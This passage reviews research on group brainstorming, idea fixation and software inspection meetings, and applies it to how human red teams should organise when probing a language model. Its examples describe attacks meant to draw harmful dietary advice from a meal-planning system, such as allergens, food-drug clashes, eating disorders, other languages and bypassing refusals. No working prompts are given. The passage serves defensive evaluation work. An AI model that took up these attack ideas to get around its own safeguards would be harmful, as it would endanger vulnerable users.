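They divided 60 psychology students into groups of four and asked for ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some groups sat round a table. In others, each student sat in a separate room with a microphone and four lights, one for each member of the group. A sensor switched on a student's light when that student began to speak and switched it off after 1.5 seconds of silence. Some students had to keep quiet while anyone else's light was on, as they would in a conversation. Of these, some heard the others through earphones and some heard nothing. Other students had the same lights but could ignore them, and the rest brainstormed alone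 in the usual way.

| Arrangement | Had to wait | Heard the others | Average number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round a table | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 102.7 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | No | No | 106.0 |

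Students who obeyed the lights without earphones worked under almost the same conditions as a nominal group. Nobody else in the group could hear their ideas, so they had no reason to fear being judged, and no conversation distracted them. They still had fewer than half as many ideas as students who could ignore the lights. Adding earphones made no significant difference. Sitting at a table together didn't either, although those groups had somewhat more ideas than the students who obeyed the lights. Diehl and Stroebe attributed 96 per cent of the variation between the five arrangements to whether people had to wait.

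They therefore concluded that production blocking was the main cause of the loss. However, each arrangement had only three groups, and they never varied all three causes in one experiment. Everybody also expected to be assessed individually, so free riding could still add to the loss in groups where nobody is accountable.

A larger experiment gave similar results. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming* (1992) reports on 171 introductory psychology students in groups of three. Groups with little production blocking produced significantly more ideas than groups with a lot. Outside evaluation had no significant harmful effect.

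In 1991, other psychologists published a meta-analysis, which combined the results of many earlier experiments. It confirmed that larger groups lost more. Losses were also larger when an experimenter was present and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down. The psychologists thought social explanations, such as worry about being watched, fitted this pattern better than turn-taking did. Diehl and Stroebe criticized the analysis in print. Their experiment with the lights is better evidence on this point, because it changed the waiting and kept most other things the same, while the experiments in a meta-analysis differ in many ways at once. But worry can also reduce output, as their second experiment shows.

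### Why waiting costs ideas

It is surprising that waiting matters so much, because people who had been saving up ideas had time to say them at the end. The students at the table talked for only 73 per cent of the time available, and in the experiment with the schoolboys, groups voiced more than 90 per cent of their ideas in the first 10 to 12 minutes of a 15-minute session.

One objection is that the comparison is still unfair, because four people working alone for 15 minutes have an hour of speaking time between them, while four people at a table share 15 minutes. Diehl and Stroebe considered giving groups the full hour, but argued that this might favour the groups unfairly, since members can think while others talk. They also argued that group members would have to be more than four times as productive as people working alone to make up for the extra time. Similarly, an organiser who pays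 red-teamers by the hour would pay four times as much for the hour-long group session as for four people working alone for 15 minutes.

Diehl and Stroebe first suspected that people are less motivated in groups, because a group member can relax and let others talk, while someone working alone has to do all the talking. They also noted that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so someone waiting to speak may not be able to develop new ones.

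Later work concentrated on memory. *How the group affects the mind* (Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) presents a model of brainstorming as a repeated search with two stages. A person first activates relevant knowledge in long-term memory, then uses it to produce ideas. Sometimes the search produces nothing, and the person has to try again or give up.

Suppose Carla is thinking about food and medicine. Heart pills remind her of grapefruit, and the combination gives her an idea for an attack. If she has to wait to say it, she must keep it in mind, and the knowledge that might have led to her next idea can fade. If she also doesn't know when her turn will come, she has to listen for a gap in the conversation, which makes it harder to start on a different subject. According to *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, long waits interfere with the stage of producing ideas, and unpredictable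 waits interfere with the more effortful stage of activating knowledge.

Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003) tested this in *Production blocking and idea generation*, using three experiments in which people worked alone at computers that imposed delays like those of a conversation. Relatively long delays disrupted how people organised their search for ideas. Unpredictable delays made them move less readily between different kinds of ideas. The second effect would matter more for coverage, since a red-teamer who stays on one kind of attack may leave whole risk areas untouched.

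The model may also explain why group brainstorming is popular. Nijstad and Stroebe argue that people's enjoyment, satisfaction and willingness to continue depend on how often their search for an idea fails. People working alone notice every failure, but in a group, other people's talk may hide some of them, so members may be satisfied with a session that produced little.

### Removing the wait

If waiting is the main problem, groups that don't take turns should do as well as people working apart. Rietzschel and Nijstad report that experiments have found this with electronic brainstorming, where people type at the same time and read one another's ideas on a screen, and with brainwriting, where they write ideas on paper and pass them round. There is also some evidence that people using these methods have ideas they would probably not have had alone.

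This is consistent with the memory model, in which another person's idea can activate knowledge that somebody would otherwise not have thought of, as when Carla's remark about grapefruit reminds Dev of a drug his grandmother takes. At a table, the harm from waiting to speak outweighs this benefit. On a screen, people can read others' ideas when it suits them and ignore them when they are busy with their own. Separate experiments test whether reading other people's ideas also causes fixation.

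Taking turns can help a group that has to talk. Bouchard (1972) had groups speak in a fixed order, with members saying "pass" if they had nothing to offer, and the groups produced more ideas. Diehl and Stroebe thought the rule might have worked by making it obvious who was contributing. The later experiments on delays suggest it may also have helped by letting people know when their turn would come. In an experiment by Street (1974), groups of three also did better when each member wrote down their own ideas than when they dictated them to a recorder.

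*The effects of numerical and logical group size on computer-mediated idea generation* describes an experiment on groups of five to ten people who communicated by computer. Larger groups outperformed smaller ones. Ten people working apart would also be expected to have more ideas than five, so this result doesn't prove that contact helped. To separate the effect of contact from the effect of group size, the researchers would need nominal groups of each size.

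*Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* draws on computer simulations of how memory works in groups. It recommends exchanging ideas in writing or by computer, alternating between solitary and group work, and mixing people with different knowledge. These suggestions are promising, but a simulation's results depend on what its designers assumed about memory, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment with people.

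Diehl and Stroebe advised people to think of ideas alone, then meet to discuss and evaluate them. This assumes that a group can recognise the good ones.

### Do more ideas lead to better choices?

Companies brainstorm to get a few ideas worth using. Before 2005, two studies had examined whether nominal groups also selected better ideas, and their results differed. According to Rietzschel, Putman and Paulus (2003) found that people who had first worked alone later selected more original ideas, while Faure (2004) found no difference in the quality of the selected ideas. In both studies, the people who had worked alone made their selection together, so neither study compared choosing alone with choosing in a group.

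*Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) compared people who brainstormed together with people who brainstormed alone. Rietzschel's thesis gives the details. Students at the University of Amsterdam suggested ways to improve teaching in their psychology department and then picked their four best ideas. They were in groups of three, whose members did both tasks either together or alone, and the analysis covered 42 groups. A rater who didn't know which group an idea came from scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility. "Teach courses in smaller groups" counted as highly unoriginal, and using hypnosis to improve students' concentration counted as highly original.

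Nominal groups averaged 57 ideas and interacting groups 27. The researchers defined high-quality ideas as those above average in both originality and feasibility, and nominal groups had 13.1 of these against 4.2 for interacting groups. But the ideas that nominal groups chose were no better than those that interacting groups chose. In both kinds of group, the chosen ideas were also no better, on average, than the ideas people didn't choose.

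The number of high-quality ideas on a group's list was almost unrelated to the originality of the ideas it chose (a correlation of 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match) or to their feasibility (0.09). Members of interacting groups produced half as many ideas as people who had worked alone, but they were just as satisfied with the number of ideas and more satisfied with their selections.

Rietzschel and his colleagues also varied whether people treated generating and choosing ideas as separate tasks or as one. Osborn's followers recommend separating them so that nobody judges too early. When the instructions combined the tasks, interacting groups slowed from 1.3 ideas a minute to 0.8. People working alone didn't slow down, and their groups averaged 68 ideas instead of 46, partly because they had more time. The advice to postpone judgement may therefore matter more for people talking to each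 other.

Rietzschel and Nijstad say that groups tend to choose feasible ideas over original ones, and that individuals have a similar bias. They also say that groups usually beat individuals on tasks with a demonstrably correct answer, because one member who finds it can convince the rest, but often don't on tasks that call for judgement.

Red-teaming contains both kinds of task. If Ana thinks of a way to get peanuts into a recipe for someone with an allergy, she can try it and read the result without first convincing the group that it's promising. But the team has to judge which attacks to try first, or which failures to put at the top of a short report. The Amsterdam experiment gives a reason to keep the full list of findings, because the people who compiled the list may not pick out the most important ones.

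### From brainstorming to separate screens

Nobody in these experiments attacked a language model, so applying the results to people who do is an inference. Production blocking in its usual form could not occur when each red-teamer types to the model at a separate screen, because nobody has to wait for someone else to stop talking before making an attempt. The two-to-one gap between nominal and interacting groups is therefore a poor guide to what such a team would lose by sharing a room.

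Red-teamers could still have to wait for other reasons. Four people who share one keyboard have to take turns, and so do people who must explain each attack to the group before trying it. A slow model might cause a similar problem even for someone working alone. If Ben has thought of his next message but can't send it until a reply arrives, he is much like the people whose computers made them wait, and he can't tell how long the reply will take. But unlike the students who obeyed the lights, he can write the idea down or open a second conversation.

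People working at separate screens could still free ride, possibly more than in the laboratory. Diehl and Stroebe attributed the small effect they found to how little effort it takes to suggest an idea. A red-teamer may need an hour of unsuccessful attempts to find one model failure and then has to write it up, so leaving the work to others saves more effort. Individual scores, like those in the Singapore contests, should discourage this. Giving each person a different risk area might also help, as the experiment with the cards suggests, because nobody could then assume that someone else was covering theirs. It would also reduce duplicates.

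Fear of judgement can also affect people who are alone, like the students who lost almost half their ideas to an imagined audience. Red-teamers often know that annotators will read their conversations, and some attacks involve typing things that people would not want colleagues to associate with them. The students lost ideas even on television and suburbs, which suggests that self-censorship isn't limited to offensive subjects. The effect on red-teamers would probably depend on what they think the annotators are looking for. Being identifiable might make them try more if they expect credit for every new attempt, but they might send only the attacks they are sure of if they expect someone to grade each one for cleverness.

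The effect of letting red-teamers talk freely between screens is harder to predict, because a model's replies give them evidence that ordinary brainstormers don't have. McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004), in *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*, studied a closer case, in which people brainstormed while trying to work out a hidden rule from accumulating evidence. Nominal groups of four still produced more ideas than groups that worked together. A red team that discusses every reply aloud may therefore lose ideas, even though the model keeps supplying new information.

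## Laboratory experiments: anchoring on others' ideas and the timing of exchange

Red-teamers who work at separate screens avoid production blocking, but they may still read one another's prompts in a shared spreadsheet or chat channel. Experiments have found that seeing other people's ideas can either narrow or stimulate the search for new ones, depending on what people see, when they see it and what the researchers count.

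### Anchoring on a number

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People who have to estimate a number often start from one they already have and adjust it, usually by too little. University College Dublin (UCD, 2019) summarises their best-known experiment, which used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

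Red-teamers and judges also give numerical estimates, for example when they rate how serious a failure is. If Ana says her peanut recipe deserves nine out of ten, Ben's rating may end up closer to nine than it otherwise would have. But we can't infer much from the wheel experiment about which attacks Ben will think of next, because an estimate is a single number that an anchor can pull up or down, whereas a list of attacks can go in many directions. Research on fixation deals with tasks like listing attacks.

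### Copying from examples

Jansson and Smith ran the first experiments on fixation in design in 1991. They asked engineering students and professional designers to design objects such as a spill-proof disposable cup and a measuring cup for blind people, and showed some of them an example first. *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) summarises the results. Designers who had seen an example were more likely to use its features, including unsuitable ones, even when explicitly instructed not to. They also tended to omit features that the example lacked, such as an overflow device, which was missing from the sample measuring cup and from many of the designs made after seeing it.

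Such omissions could cause a red team to miss important failures. If a list of sample attacks covers allergies and medicines but not eating disorders, people who read it may write attacks similar to the examples and also leave out eating disorders.

The designers in Jansson and Smith's study may have copied because they found it hard to think of another solution that worked, or because they assumed the researchers wanted something similar. Smith and colleagues tried to rule out both explanations. In their first experiment, 94 psychology students spent 20 minutes inventing toys and another 20 inventing creatures for an uninhabited, Earth-like planet. The instructions asked for as many new and different designs as possible. Before each task, about half the students looked at three examples for 90 seconds. All the example creatures had four legs, antennae and a tail, and all the example toys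 involved a ball, electronics and vigorous exercise.

Students who had seen the examples gave tails to an average of 37 per cent of their creatures, compared with 15 per cent for students who had not. For antennae, the figures were 17 and 5 per cent. The difference for four legs was small and not statistically significant. Students in both groups drew about three creatures each, so counting ideas alone would not have revealed the effect.

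In the second experiment, some students did another task for 23 minutes between seeing the examples and using them. The delay did not significantly weaken the effect. The third experiment tested whether instructions could prevent copying, with 80 students in four equal groups. Smith and colleagues averaged the shares of each student's creatures that had antennae, a tail and four legs:

| What students saw and heard | Average share of designs with each feature |
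|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
| Examples only | 25% |
| Examples, with a request to be as different as possible | 33% |
| Examples, with a request to produce similar ideas | 44% |

Asking students to be different did not reduce copying. Those students copied more than students who saw the examples without the request, although the difference was not significant. The gap between 16 and 25 per cent also fell just short of significance in this experiment, but the first two experiments, which had larger groups, found a clear effect of examples.

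Asking students for similar ideas increased copying, so the other students were probably not already trying to copy. Smith and colleagues think they copied because what they had just seen came to mind easily and got in the way of other ideas, much as reading part of a list aloud makes the rest harder to recall.

People can also follow the theme of examples without repeating any of their details. Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed participants example creatures whose shared features all related to hostility. The participants' own creatures had hostile features that were not in any of the examples. Similarly, a red-teamer who reads five prompts about poisoning might write a sixth that duplicates none of them but stays in the same risk area.

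These experiments may overstate how much ordinary examples narrow people's ideas, because the researchers deliberately built the same features into every example. Some design researchers have found that warnings reduce fixation, while others, like Smith and colleagues, have found that they do not. George and Wiley (2020), in *Need Something Different?*, studied the possibility that examples help people avoid obvious ideas by showing them which ideas are obvious. That is also the reasoning behind showing red-teamers a list of known failures.

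### When group members narrow one another's search

Members of an interacting group get examples from each other rather than from a set an experimenter chose in advance. Larey and Paulus reported in 1999 that interacting groups covered fewer categories of ideas than nominal groups. This comparison alone doesn't show that hearing others' ideas narrowed anyone's thinking, because nominal groups usually produce more ideas, and a longer list tends to cover more categories.

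In 2011, Kohn and Smith separated the effect of seeing other people's ideas from the effect of waiting for a turn. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes their three experiments. Undergraduates spent 20 minutes at a computer listing ways to improve Texas A&M University. In the first experiment, half of them could read the ideas of three other people in a chat window. The rest worked alone, and their ideas were pooled to form nominal groups. The nominal groups had more ideas and covered more categories, although nobody in the chat groups had to wait for a turn. This result differs from the electronic brainstorming experiments in which typing groups did as well as nominal ones, so removing the wait may not always remove the disadvantage of working in a group.

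In the second experiment, each participant had one partner, who secretly worked for the researchers. The partner sent between one and twenty typical ideas from the most common categories in the first experiment, such as transport and food. Participants who received many of these ideas covered fewer categories and rarely reached the uncommon ones, and their ideas were less novel. They produced about as many ideas in total, so they must have had more in each category they covered.

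This is the laboratory evidence that bears most directly on the worry about shared spreadsheets. If Ben reads twenty prompts about peanuts, he may send as many prompts as before but make them all about nuts, shellfish and milk, so his productivity would look normal. Whether the team lost anything would depend on how many of the remaining failures involved allergies and how many lay elsewhere.

The third experiment tested a break as a remedy. Among participants who received typical ideas during the first half of the session, those who then did an unrelated task for five minutes produced 86 per cent more ideas in the second half, and covered 57 per cent more categories, than those who took no break. The break made no difference to people who had not received any ideas in the first half. Kohn's dissertation on the same subject, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, however, describes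 the findings on breaks as mixed.

*Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), a meta-analysis of experiments in which people set a problem aside and came back to it, found that the break helped overall. It helped more on tasks that call for many different answers than on word or visual puzzles. The benefit was smaller when people spent the break on something mentally demanding, so a red-teamer who spends it marking other people's findings may gain less.

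### When other people's ideas help

Experiments on stimulation use much the same method as the second of Kohn and Smith's experiments, but often reach more favourable results. Dugosh and colleagues reported in 2000 that people who listened to recorded ideas while brainstorming could produce more of their own, particularly if they were told to pay attention to the recording. In a follow-up, *Cognitive and social comparison processes in brainstorming*, Dugosh and Paulus (2004) exposed 160 people to many or few ideas, either common or unique. People came up with more further ideas after exposure to many ideas than to few, and after exposure to common ideas than to unique ones. However, people can have many more ideas without having more varied ones.

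Nijstad and colleagues (2002), in *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*, showed some participants ideas from many different categories while they worked and showed others ideas that were all similar. The varied ideas led people to cover more categories, and the similar ones led them to have more ideas within a category. This fits the memory model from the brainstorming research, in which each idea activates related knowledge. Twenty ideas from different categories therefore activate a wider range of knowledge than twenty ideas about transport.

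It also helps explain Kohn and Smith's result, since their secret partner drew on the most common categories. Members of a real group are likely to do the same, because common ideas are the ones most people have, so a red team that shares its findings as they arrive will mostly share the easy ones.

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), a meta-analysis of 43 design studies, is the widest summary of the evidence on examples. People who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, and more of their ideas resembled the examples. But their ideas were also more novel, and people who copied more tended to have better solutions. Novelty and quality improved most when the examples were few and uncommon. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example may lead someone to search one remote part of a problem thoroughly instead of moving between different parts.

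Examples can therefore make a person's ideas both narrower and more original. Suppose Carla shows Dev her grapefruit finding, and he spends an hour on clashes between foods and medicines. He might find four obscure failures that nobody else would have reached, and never try eating disorders. This would increase coverage of the system's failures, even though Dev covered fewer of the listed risk areas. If everyone on the team responded to the same finding this way, the team would explore one area six times. If each person read a different unusual finding, the team could search several remote areas thoroughly. A shared list can harm a team even if all 43 studies are right, because they measured how examples affect the person who sees them, and coverage depends on all the members together.

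People also respond differently to the same material. In *Stimulating creativity. Matching person and context* (2019), some participants did well after receiving novel ideas and others after receiving everyday ones, depending on how much they needed structure and autonomy. *Inspiration and fixation* reviewed 25 studies that followed a similar approach and found that their methods and results varied greatly. This literature doesn't establish how many examples a red team should see, but it does support showing people varied material instead of many similar successes, and being wary of showing common attacks when the aim is a wide range of attacks.

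### Working apart before exchanging ideas

Several procedures try to get the benefits of exchange without the early narrowing. The oldest in wide use is the nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970. The name is confusing, because members of a nominal group never meet, while people using the technique do. It has four steps:

1. Everyone silently writes down ideas on the same question.
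2. Members read out one idea each in turn, and a facilitator writes it where all can see it. Nobody discusses the ideas yet, and the turns continue until the lists run out.
3. The group goes through the ideas one by one to clarify them and merge duplicates.
4. Each person privately ranks or scores the ideas, and the facilitator adds up the results.

The first step prevents production blocking and fixation while people produce most of their ideas. The private vote prevents the first score from anchoring the rest. Reading the ideas aloud takes time, and a member who hears someone else read out the same idea learns early that it was obvious.

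In brainwriting, people begin to exchange ideas much sooner. In the 6-3-5 version, six people each write three ideas in five minutes, then pass their sheets to the next person. After six turns, or 30 minutes, the group can have up to 108 ideas, including duplicates. Each person works without seeing anyone else's ideas for only the first five minutes, and by the last turn, the sheet they receive already has 15 ideas on it. The ideas could be varied if the sheets develop differently, or similar across all six sheets if everyone starts with the obvious ones.

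Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, compared teamwork with what they call a hybrid process. They put 44 students from a product design course into groups of four and gave each group two tasks, inventing sports products and inventing products for student rooms. Each group did one task in each condition. In the team condition, the students worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid condition, they worked alone for 10 minutes, ranked their own ideas, then spent 20 minutes discussing them and adding new ones. Each group finally had five minutes to agree on its best five ideas. A panel of 41 business students rated the ideas from 1 to 10 for business value.

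| | Together throughout | Alone, then together |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 11.82 | 28.45 |
| Average rating of all ideas | 4.52 | 4.79 |
| Average rating of the five best ideas | 5.18 | 6.03 |
| Average rating of the five ideas the group chose | 4.77 | 4.63 |

Hybrid groups, whose members began apart, had 2.4 times as many ideas as the teams, and their best ideas were clearly better. Yet the ideas they chose were no better than the teams' choices, and the panel rated them slightly below the average for all the hybrid groups' ideas. When 88 potential customers rated how likely they were to buy the same products, the hybrid groups' choices scored higher, at 4.95 against 4.63. The rankings people made alone predicted the outside ratings better than the rankings either kind of group agreed on.

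Girotra and colleagues also tested the common belief that people in a team improve one another's ideas. Three coders compared each product with the one before it and gave a point for each of three features the two shared, such as the type of product. Teams built on previous ideas slightly more, scoring 2.41 against 2.20, but groups that built more on previous ideas did not produce more or better ideas. In one analysis, ideas that built on others were worse.

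The students received no payment or prize. The researchers judged success by the quality of the best few ideas, and would accept 99 bad ideas for one outstanding one. A red team also needs to find moderately serious failures, because these need repair even if someone has found a worse one. The number of ideas is therefore the more useful result for a red team, but it may overstate the benefit of starting apart. The paper doesn't describe removing duplicates, which four people working separately on the same problem would probably produce. It also has no groups whose members worked alone for the full 30 minutes. The experiment therefore shows that starting apart is better than working together throughout, but not that the 20 minutes of discussion added anything.

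Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, included people who never interacted. According to an account of the study on the website WordDisk, 309 people worked in teams of three on the travelling salesman problem. They had to find the shortest route that visits each of 25 cities and returns to the start. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible routes, so nobody can check them all, and a person can easily settle for a good route that small changes don't improve.

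In a route-finding task, participants saw their teammates' solutions all the time, some of the time or never. Teams with constant contact had good solutions on average, but they explored less and found the best route less often. Teams without contact found the best route frequently but had a worse average. Teams with intermittent contact found the best route frequently and had a high average. Their solutions improved most in rounds when they saw each other's work after a period apart. In Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*, Shore, one of the researchers, said that people working alone have no choice but to try something new. He also warned that the task is very stylised.

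The experiment rewarded short routes, so participants gained by copying a teammate's shorter route, but a red-teamer who copies a working attack usually adds only a duplicate. The high average would therefore be less useful to a red team than the exploration, and people who never interacted explored about as well as those with intermittent contact. Bernstein and colleagues also found that letting people save their best solution and reload it later raised the average and reduced exploration, much as constant contact did. A red-teamer's own file of successful prompts could have the same effect, even without contact with teammates.

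In another experiment, described in *Collective minds*, contact helped because people could build on what others had made. Derex and Boyd asked groups of six to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels, where later discoveries depended on earlier ones. In some groups, all six people worked together. Others split into three pairs and swapped members twice. The groups that split into pairs made more progress. Their members could pursue different lines for a while and then share their discoveries with a new partner.

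Some attacks on language models build on earlier ones. For example, one person finds a way round a refusal, and another uses it to elicit a new kind of harmful advice. An experiment on combining ideas suggests that groups are well suited to such work. The British Psychological Society reports that people working together combined rare ideas into results that judges rated as more novel and feasible than those of people working alone. This is a reason to let red-teamers meet after each has found something unusual.

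### An untested procedure for six red-teamers

The following procedure applies these findings to a red team. No experiment has tested it, and all its numbers are invented. Elif, who speaks Turkish, and Farid, who speaks Persian, have joined Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev. The six have three hours to attack the meal-planning system, and the organisers have added food for babies as a fourth risk area.

**Separate probing** lasts 60 minutes. The organisers explain the rules and what counts as harmful advice, but give no sample attacks and show no scoreboard. Each person works alone and records every attempt, including failed ones, with its risk area and method. The group makes 120 attempts in total and reports 24 findings.

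**Pooling (30 minutes).** The red-teamers take a break and do nothing demanding. Meanwhile, the organisers merge the duplicates and are left with 14 distinct failures, a redundancy of 24 ÷ 14, or about 1.7. They then draw a map of what the team has tried:

| Risk area | Single request in English | Longer conversation in English | Any request in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 40 attempts, 5 failures | 14 attempts, 2 failures | 2 attempts, 0 failures |
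| Food and medicine | 22 attempts, 3 failures | 8 attempts, 2 failures | 0 attempts |
| Eating disorders | 12 attempts, 0 failures | 3 attempts, 1 failure | 0 attempts |
| Food for babies | 15 attempts, 1 failure | 4 attempts, 0 failures | 0 attempts |

The map should include failed attempts because an empty cell can mean either that nobody has tried or that every attempt failed. Nobody has asked about babies in another language, so the team knows nothing about that cell. The team has made 12 single requests about eating disorders, and all of them failed, which is weak evidence that the system handles them well. If one such request in ten worked, the chance of 12 failures in a row would still be 0.9¹², or 28 per cent.

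The second round lasts 60 minutes and is aimed at the gaps. Everyone sees the map but not the prompts behind it. The map shows varied areas and marks the crowded ones, while the full list would show 24 mostly familiar attacks. Elif and Farid take the languages column, each in their own language. Ana and Ben take eating disorders, and Carla and Dev take longer conversations about food for babies. Each pair's members work separately, so the overlap between their findings can still give a rough idea of how much remains to be found.

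For the last 15 minutes of this round, everyone sets the map aside and looks for harm that fits none of its rows. The map could cause the same problem as the measuring cup without an overflow device, because a risk area the organisers forgot doesn't show up on it as a gap. For example, someone might notice that the system recommends wild mushrooms and add a row.

In a 30-minute meeting, the six read one another's prompts for the first time. They first score the severity of each failure privately, so that nobody's score anchors the others. They then try to combine unusual findings, such as Elif's way of getting advice in Turkish and Carla's question about heart medicine, and test the combinations on the system. The organisers keep the full list of failures, whatever the group thinks of them.

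During the half-hour break, six people working at the first round's pace of 20 attempts an hour each could have made 60 more attempts. The break is worthwhile only if the map adds more to the second round's findings than those attempts would have. The method also depends on the organisers' categories, and a coarse map would hide gaps that a finer one would reveal.

Researchers could test this procedure by randomly assigning teams of six either to follow it or to work separately for three hours. A judge who doesn't know which team is which would count the distinct failures. A third set of teams should work separately but receive assigned risk areas and languages at the start. If this third set found as many failures as the teams with the map, the benefit would come from dividing up the work, and organisers could skip the pooling.

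## Studies of people who search for faults in software

Unlike people who brainstorm ways to reduce unemployment, red-teamers find out whether their ideas work, because the model replies to each attack. Someone else can then repeat the attack to check the result. A second report of the same failure has little value, since the developers already know about it. Security testers who probe computer networks work under much the same conditions. People who inspect software documents get no replies, but others can check the faults they report, and duplicate reports are just as unhelpful.

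In *Toward Building Self-Sustaining Groups in PCR-based Tasks through Implicit Coordination*, Lowry, Roberts and colleagues (2009) studied heuristic evaluation, in which people check a program's screens and menus against a short list of design rules. They say it also differs from brainstorming because evaluators look for things that match a known pattern instead of trying to be original. Red-teamers do both, since they have to invent an attack and then recognise a harmful reply.

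### Do meetings find more faults?

In a software inspection, several reviewers look for faults in a design document or a piece of code. They usually read it alone first, then meet to go through it together. Supporters of the meeting believe that discussion brings out faults that nobody would have found alone.

Lawrence Votta tested this belief at the American telephone company AT&T in 1993 by counting the faults that reviewers first raised at the meeting. In design inspections, these made up about 5 per cent of all the faults found, and reviewers had typically known about the rest beforehand. But in a later study of more than 100 code inspections at the same company, the figure was 33 per cent. Reviewers raised no new faults at many of those meetings, and at some the share was as high as 80 per cent.

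In *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (1995), McCarthy, Porter and colleagues tried to explain the difference. AT&T developers told them that some reviewers searched for faults while reading alone and used the meeting to report them. Others read alone only to familiarise themselves with the code, then searched for faults at the meeting. Reviewers of the second kind will find many faults at meetings even if discussion doesn't help them. Field notes from the code inspections were consistent with this explanation. In the 40 per cent of inspections with detailed enough notes, only 30 per cent of the faults first found at the meeting had come up during or just after a visible discussion. Reviewers may have found the rest simply because they were looking at the code a second time.

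To separate the second look from the conversation, McCarthy and colleagues put 21 graduate students into teams of three. The teams inspected specifications for a water-level monitor, with 42 known faults, and a car's cruise control, with 26. Each inspection had two sessions of up to two and a half hours, arranged in one of three ways:

| First session | Second session | Average share of known faults found |
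|---|---|---|
| Read alone without noting faults | Meet to search for faults | 19% |
| Search alone | Meet to pool faults and look for more | 23% |
| Search alone | Search alone again | 46% |

Teams whose members searched alone in both sessions found twice as many faults as teams whose members searched alone and then met. Individual reviewers in both kinds of team had found similar numbers of faults in the first session, so the advantage seems to have come from spending the second session searching instead of meeting. The experiment had only seven teams and 13 completed inspections. Porter later repeated it with 27 professional developers, and inspections without meetings again found more faults.

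Meetings could still be worthwhile if they exposed kinds of faults that people miss alone. Nine of the 42 water-level faults and three of the 26 cruise-control faults were found more often in inspections with meetings than in those without. With so few teams, some faults would show this pattern by chance, and McCarthy and colleagues found in simulations that they often couldn't have distinguished chance from a real effect of meetings.

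These experiments included groups whose members worked alone throughout, which the product-design study in the previous section did not. They also make a fairer comparison for red-teaming than counting ideas does, because every reviewer had the same total time and the researchers counted only real faults and counted each one once.

### Faults lost at the meeting

Meetings can also shorten a list. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, used the same two specifications with 48 graduate students and 18 professional developers, again in teams of three. Members searched alone for up to two hours, then met for up to two hours to produce the team's report. Porter and Votta compared this report with the members' own lists:

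| Share of all known faults | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| First found at the meeting | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| On a member's list but missing from the team's report | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| Net change | −1.7% | −3.3% |

By the professionals' figures, a typical meeting on a document with 42 faults found about two new faults and lost about three. The net changes were not significantly different from zero. Porter and Votta suggest that faults may be lost because colleagues talk a reviewer out of them, or because the reviewer forgets them or cannot reconstruct them. Their teams met within a day or two of reading the document. In industry the gap is often a week or two, so losses there could be larger.

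The 5 per cent gain is a share of all the known faults, whereas Votta's earlier figure of 5 per cent was a share of the faults that the inspection found. The professional teams reported only about 27 per cent of the known faults on average. Nearly a fifth of what they reported therefore came from the meeting, although meetings did not make their lists longer.

Organisers can avoid the losses by keeping every individual list and adding any new faults found at the meeting. The professionals would then have gained five percentage points from meeting, but they would still have spent up to six person-hours on it. McCarthy and colleagues' results suggest they could have used that time better by searching alone.

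*Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* reports a larger comparison, covering 31 teams that inspected a requirements document. Again, the members' separate lists, once pooled, contained significantly more faults of every class than the reports their teams produced after meeting. Teams that put more effort into the meeting gained more from it. This may be because longer meetings allow people to build on one another's observations, or because teams keep talking when they are already finding faults.

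### Removing false alarms

Reviewers also report false positives, things that turn out not to be faults, and meetings help remove them. Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, compared reviews with and without meetings in 24 groups of three. Reviews with meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more faults, but they were significantly better at reducing false positives, and participants preferred them. Porter and Johnson (1997), in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, reanalysed this experiment and the Maryland one by McCarthy and colleagues in a common framework and found the two sets of results strikingly similar.

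In *Team Synergy in Software Inspections*, Hungerford and Hevner (1997) suggest why groups are better at checking faults than at finding them. Whether software is correct can almost always be demonstrated, and groups usually accept a demonstrable answer once a member proposes it. They cite a study of 222 student groups whose members took tests alone and then together. On average, the groups scored 8.8 per cent higher than their best member, and 215 of them beat that member. The students were choosing between answers that somebody had already worked out, much as a meeting does when it decides whether a reported fault is real. Finding faults is different because reviewers can't propose a fault they haven't noticed.

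This gives red teams a reason to meet after probing, but less reason to meet during it. It also suggests that a group should be allowed to mark a finding as doubtful without deleting it, so that a real failure stays on record even if the group wrongly doubts it.

### Giving people different things to look for

Porter and Votta mainly wanted to compare ways of searching. Some teams worked from a general list of fault types, and others from a detailed checklist that every member shared. In a third set of teams, one member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the last for missing or ambiguous functions.

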